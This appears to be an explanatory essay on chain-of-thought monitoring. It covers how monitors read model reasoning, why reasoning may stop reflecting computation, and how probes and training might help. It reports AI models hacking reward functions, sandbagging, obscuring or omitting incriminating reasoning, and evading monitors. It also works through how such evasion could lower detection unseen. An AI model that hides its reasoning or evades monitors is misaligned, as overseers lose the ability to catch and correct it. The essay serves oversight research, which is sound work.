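Decoupling matters most where developers read the reasoning to catch a model doing something it shouldn't. Korbak and colleagues define a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and other relevant information, and flags suspicious cases. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one, or have someone look more closely. The monitor is usually a language model itself. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the typical arrangement as one frontier AI agent reviewing another's actions and the text it uses to plan them.

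### What a monitor needs from the text

A model's reasoning can reveal things that its answers don't, because reinforcement learning usually rewards the final result and shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to that result. The reasoning can therefore still show an intention that would lower the model's reward if it appeared in the answer. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward function, and one that explained it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

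In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, score a monitor by

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of misbehavior that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of acceptable behavior that it lets pass. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all behavior at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

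Rerouting alone does not necessarily make a monitor less accurate. A monitor only needs text that differs recognizably between misconduct and ordinary work, and it can score well even if nobody knows how the network computed its answer. In the seat-counting example, the second model hardly uses its written steps, but its text predicts its answer as well as the first model's text does, so a monitor would do equally well on both.

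Decoupling does remove a safeguard, though. When a model's answer depends on its written steps, leaving them out makes the answer worse, so training that rewards good answers tends to bring the steps back. Once the model reaches the answer directly, without using those steps, the text can lose its connection to the answer without hurting performance, and the same training does nothing to restore that connection.

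### A fall in detection that transcripts would not show

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the incidents that a model plans in its written reasoning and 30% of the rest, which it can notice only from the model's actions. Let u be the share of incidents that the model does not plan in the text. The monitor then catches a share

D = 0.90(1 − u) + 0.30u = 0.90 − 0.60u

of all incidents. With u at 5%, it catches 87%. If further training raises u to 40%, it catches 66%, and the number of missed incidents rises from 13 in 100 to 34.

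The transcripts could look the same, because the written reasoning in the additional missed incidents is ordinary and plausible. Correct alarms would fall from 87 to 66 per 100 incidents, and a developer who didn't know how many incidents there had been might conclude that the model was behaving better.

A developer could notice the change by investigating each incident the monitor caught and recording whether the reasoning contained a plan. The share of caught incidents with no plan in the text would rise from 1.7% (1.5 of every 87) before the change to 18% (12 of every 66) afterwards. This works only if the monitor catches some incidents from actions alone. Otherwise, every caught incident would have a plan in its text, and the developer would see only fewer alarms.

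A benchmark could also miss the change. If the model has to plan the staged incidents in writing to carry them out, the monitor will keep catching 90% of them even if the model's written reasoning no longer reflects its computation on other tasks.

### Why hard tasks should force a plan into the text

The main reason to expect u to stay low is the necessity argument. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) defended it in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. As Korbak and colleagues lay it out, it has four premises:

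1. The most severe harms require long planning and reasoning.
2. That reasoning takes more steps in a row than the network can perform internally, so the model has to write down intermediate results.
3. The model writes them in language that people can understand.
4. A monitor that reads them can therefore recognize the plan.

Korbak and colleagues use the term "externalized reasoning property" for reasoning steps that are both written out and readable. They expect the property to hold by default because pretraining on human text gives models a strong habit of using words as people do. They distinguish cases where a model needs to write out its reasoning from a mere *propensity* to do so, where it writes its plan although it could manage without. Monitoring that depends on propensity still catches incidents but is less robust, and it is unclear how much of the success of monitors so far came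 from necessity and how much from propensity.

The first premise is open to doubt even if the others hold. Korbak and colleagues think it probably holds for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage, but they doubt that it holds for every dangerous action, especially as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. For example, an agent with permission to delete a database can do so with a single command.

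The second premise fits the finding that models depend on written steps mainly when a task is hard for them. But the threshold at which a task becomes hard for them changes over time, and it has changed a lot in 2026.

### Work that models do without writing

AISI used mathematics problems to measure *no-CoT capability*, which is how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning. It expressed difficulty as the time a strong competition mathematics student would need. The Chinese news site ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing any reasoning. The best model AISI had previously tested reached about 6 minutes.

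Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and a student's time is only a rough guide to the number of consecutive steps a network needs. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because the key idea is hard to find, while a model that recognizes the idea needs only a short calculation. Competition mathematics is also not much like planning a long series of actions. Still, the rise is nearly sevenfold, so it is unsafe to assume that current models need written steps for a task because last year's models did.

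Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, examined what drives this capability. They found that it improves as the base model's *perplexity* falls. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled further evidence of a strong correlation and urged all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

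One plausible explanation is that human writing skips steps. To predict the result that follows "and so the total is", a model must do the omitted work within its layers, and a model that predicts such text better has presumably learned to do more of this work. If so, the main objective of pretraining makes the second premise less likely to hold, and developers could not prevent this without giving up much of what makes their models better.

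Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. The design that attracted the most attention is the *looped transformer*, which runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. The extra passes let a result from a later layer return to earlier layers without first being written as a token. This weakens the claim that long chains of steps must pass through the text.

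It is less clear how far looping explains Astra. Shortly before the model's release, The Information reported that Astra used looping, which would make some or all of its reasoning invisible. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (Wallstreetcn 华尔街见闻, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, most of the jump from 6 to 40 minutes probably comes from better use of the available depth, which would fit the finding on perplexity.

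In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, an essay translated by Wallstreetcn, Raschka (2026) also rejects looping as the reason for Astra's shorter reasoning. Raschka argues that abler models need less written reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable. This is a fair point about length, but it does not explain how a model solves a 40-minute problem with no written reasoning, which is the ability that matters for the necessity argument.

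### Control over what the reasoning shows

Even a model that has to write out its steps might learn to word them so that they reveal less. *CoT controllability* measures whether it could. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a test called CoT-Control, with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a question from an established benchmark with an instruction to write the reasoning in a certain way, such as only in lowercase, without certain keywords or with a given word in every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

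The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instructions, yet kept failing, so they had not misunderstood what was asked. Larger models scored somewhat higher, though the gain tapered off, and longer reasoning lowered scores. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly. Automatically optimized prompts raised scores on the instructions used for the optimization, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

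OpenAI found these results reassuring and began reporting controllability for its new models. It also acknowledged that nobody knew why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and that following style instructions is only a proxy for what a model with its own aims might do. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase might still be able to omit a sentence from it.

By the end of the year, the evidence was less comforting. ifeng Tech reports that AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models it had explicitly instructed to do this, so the result does not show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

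The two OpenAI studies report seemingly conflicting effects of reinforcement learning, but they may both be right. In the March study, the controllability of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. In November, Wang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text that other models generated. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone gives a model no practice in following instructions about style, while a broader mixture of tasks might teach it to follow instructions everywhere, including in its reasoning. If that guess is correct, the effect on controllability depends more on the kind of reinforcement learning than on the amount.

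Low controllability would not rule out rerouting. A network can start computing its answer in a different way even if it cannot shape its text on request, and none of the changes described in earlier sections required the model to hide anything. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that the two together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more intelligent.

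Direct tests also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind acknowledged a similar decline for Gemini 4 Argon, according to ifeng Tech. AISI found that recent models got past an action-only monitor more often than earlier models had. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who did the AISI work, conclude that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

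AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning. Monitoring should work in these cases if the necessity argument is right. That argument still applies, but to fewer tasks than before, as Korbak and colleagues had warned.

### Steps that matter and steps that look important

The last premise is that a reader of the text can recognize what is going on in it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill, telling from the words alone which steps changed the course of the reasoning.

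They measured a step's actual importance by its *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning. Let V(s) be the probability that a model which continues from the text s will end with the answer it originally gave. If a is the next step, its advantage is

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s).

To estimate V, they had the model continue 50 times from every point in its reasoning. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had shifted the probability by more than 0.1. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in much the same way, that it might have made an error. The first remark, about the problem setup, changed nothing. The second, about the coordinates of point A, led it to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

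Consequential steps are rare, making up 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote on mathematics problems with its thinking mode off. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick them out, the best one scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models they trained for the task did better, especially on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, close to the attainable maximum of about 61%. When the answer was right, 8–16% were consequential, well above the 2% expected by chance but far below the maximum of 72%. The trained models may have done well on wrong answers partly because the consequential step was often the one that announced the answer, which is easy to spot.

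The other 98% of steps may still have contributed to the answer. Du and colleagues compute V by letting the model continue its written reasoning, so a step that the model would almost always have written anyway has an advantage near zero, even if the answer depends on it. In their example, a strong model working through a logical expression reaches the right result from any starting point, so every step scores zero, although skipping one might ruin the result. By the same reasoning, a model that reliably wrote out and carried out a harmful plan might have no steps that score as consequential.

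The finding matters less for a monitor, which looks for a stated plan and doesn't need to rank steps by their influence. It matters more after an incident, when an investigator wants to know which step led the model astray and may wrongly pick the sentence that sounds most decisive.

Du and colleagues also applied the measure to a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, now in thinking mode, 100 moral dilemmas in which most people had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. The share of responses containing a consequential step fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong. The share agreeing with the hint's verdict rose from 37% to 95%. The hint seems to have settled the verdict before the reasoning began, so someone reading the reasoning would see deliberation even though the outcome was hardly ever in doubt.

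### How much unfaithfulness matters

Researchers draw different lessons from results like these. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation and that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous where people rely on it. Others think the problem is overstated, partly because a hint the model doesn't mention can still affect the answer through the written steps. Dhoot's finding that models usually mention hints they have to decode supports this view, since misconduct that takes planning is more like a coded hint than like a professor's casual opinion. Korbak and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that the text is an incomplete record but would still monitor it.

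Much of the disagreement turns on what someone means to do with the text. Suppose that 1% of a model's tasks involve misconduct and that the monitor from the invented example wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it catches 87% of incidents, the chance of misconduct in a task that it passes as clean is

0.01 × 0.13 / (0.01 × 0.13 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14%.

If the monitor catches 66% of incidents, the chance that an unflagged task contains one is about 0.36%. Even the weakened monitor therefore reduces the risk in unflagged tasks to about a third of the original 1%, so Korbak and colleagues are right that imperfect text is worth reading. But a developer who still assumed a 0.14% risk would underestimate it by a factor of 2.6, which means more than 2,000 additional uncaught incidents across a million tasks.

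Barez and colleagues' warning applies most to a developer who treats clean written reasoning as proof that a model is safe. Korbak and colleagues agree, writing that when a model doesn't need to think out loud, monitoring can catch some misbehavior but is not strong evidence of safety, because harmful reasoning may take place in the activations.

The claim that unfaithfulness is overstated is strongest for hard tasks and for the models researchers tested it on. In a 2026 post, Jordan Taylor of AISI wrote, as a personal view, that oversight was "Not great, not terrible", since people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things. Taylor added that oversight may be easy today compared with what more capable models will require. The measurements AISI published in December give more weight to this second remark than to the first.

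### Repeating causal tests at every checkpoint

If training can decouple a model's computation from its written reasoning, testing only at release is not enough. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how far a model's answers depend on its written reasoning and what the model can do without writing any, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines during training. Earlier checkpoints are usually less capable, so a company under competitive pressure may be reluctant to go back to one.

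Developers could check for decoupling by running two tests on each checkpoint, using tasks that resemble the incidents they fear. One is a crossover test with planted errors, and the other measures what the checkpoint can do without written reasoning. A steady change in scores across checkpoints would be a warning, provided that a control edit showed no similar change, but no single score would establish how much a model relies on its reasoning.

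The number of cases needed depends on how suddenly the change occurs. To distinguish a detection rate of 87% from one of 66% with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 60 staged incidents per checkpoint. If u rose only from 5% to 10%, detection would fall from 87% to 84%, and the same test would need more than 2,000 incidents per checkpoint. A developer who compared each checkpoint only with the previous one could therefore miss a series of small declines. Comparing every checkpoint with the same early baseline would let the developer detect their combined effect.

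Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) publicly released some tools for this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*: most of OpenAI's test sets, the code for g-mean², and a "cross-fit" method of filtering out cases dominated by noise. Cross-fitting generally means choosing cases with one part of the data and scoring them with another, which avoids the selection effect that weakened Hong and colleagues' causal check.

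Testers must also label whether the model misbehaved in each staged incident. A LessWrong post on how to evaluate monitorability points out that this is often very hard to determine from the model's outputs, and that labeling errors make the estimate less reliable. If a tester mislabels 5% of cases, a true fall of three points is hard to distinguish from a change in the labeling errors.

### Reading internal states

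A monitor that reads activations does not depend on what the model writes, so it might catch some incidents that can't be detected from the text. Boppana and colleagues' probes could read DeepSeek-R1's answers to easy questions before the text revealed them. But recognizing which of four options a model favors is much easier than recognizing an intention that nobody has specified in advance.

Probes have a mixed record of detecting deception. *Rogue AI agents*, a forum post, describes AISI's work on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. Deception probes performed well, while a language model that read only the outward behavior did worse as the tasks got harder. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes also did worse. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI had no other technique to fall back on for looking inside its deployed models,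 although it was investing more in alternatives.

A developer would also have to retrain and check the probes at every checkpoint. A probe learns its direction from one version of a model, and further training may move the information elsewhere, as Dalton's decoding of Olmo-3's states with two output layers suggests. Both retraining and checking require labeled examples of the misconduct in question. Examples in which someone instructed the model to misbehave may be poor training material, because Angdembay and colleagues' probes transferred badly from instructed rationalizations to natural ones.

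A probe adds more when it fails in different cases from the text monitor. Suppose it catches half of the incidents that the text monitor misses, whether or not the model planned them in writing. With u at 40%, total detection rises from 66% to 83%. If the probe catches half of the missed incidents that the model planned in writing but none of the others, detection rises only to 69%. Korbak and colleagues hope for layers of monitoring with uncorrelated failures, and a developer can test for this by scoring a probe separately on incidents with no visible plan.

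### Training for informative reasoning

Developers have mostly avoided rewarding or penalizing reasoning text because they fear the model would learn to write what looks good. OpenAI found in 2026 that it had accidentally rewarded or penalized the reasoning text of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It saw no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough of this pressure would do harm. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

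Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a more deliberate approach, which they and two colleagues had set out in an October paper. They add a stage of post-training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information. For a given prompt, with reasoning C and output Y, that quantity is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

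If a model complies with a request half the time and refuses half the time, the entropy of that choice, H(Y), is 1 bit. The model's reasoning carries the full bit if it always makes clear which the model will do, and no information about the choice if it reads the same either way. The objective uses no labels and no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through other training. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had learned to obscure it from a monitor, and one had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without such degradation, monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

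Mutual information alone rewards what Jia and colleagues call sufficiency. The second seat-counting model already has this, although its answer hardly depends on its text. The reported gain in relevance suggests the training did more than promote sufficiency, as Hong and colleagues' multiplication experiment and Jia and colleagues' own training also seem to have done. Crossover tests before and after the training would show whether the models had come to depend more on what they write.

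Reasoning can also predict a model's output without revealing the purpose behind it. If the output is a computer program with a concealed flaw, a complete draft of the program in the reasoning would predict the output perfectly, and H(Y | C) would be zero. A monitor would learn no more from the draft than from the program itself. The monitor needs to know the purpose behind the flaw, but an objective based on the output rewards stating that purpose only if it helps predict the output.

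Developers will have to decide whether training a model's reasoning at all is worth the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, calls the ability to monitor a model's reasoning fragile and warns that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate it. It also acknowledges that supervising the reasoning process may prove to be the right choice even if monitorability suffers. Bakker and Anwar's results suggest that supervising reasoning and keeping it monitorable need not always conflict. But they started with models that were known to be damaged, and they knew what kind of damage to look for. A developer whose model had drifted during ordinary training would first have to notice the drift.
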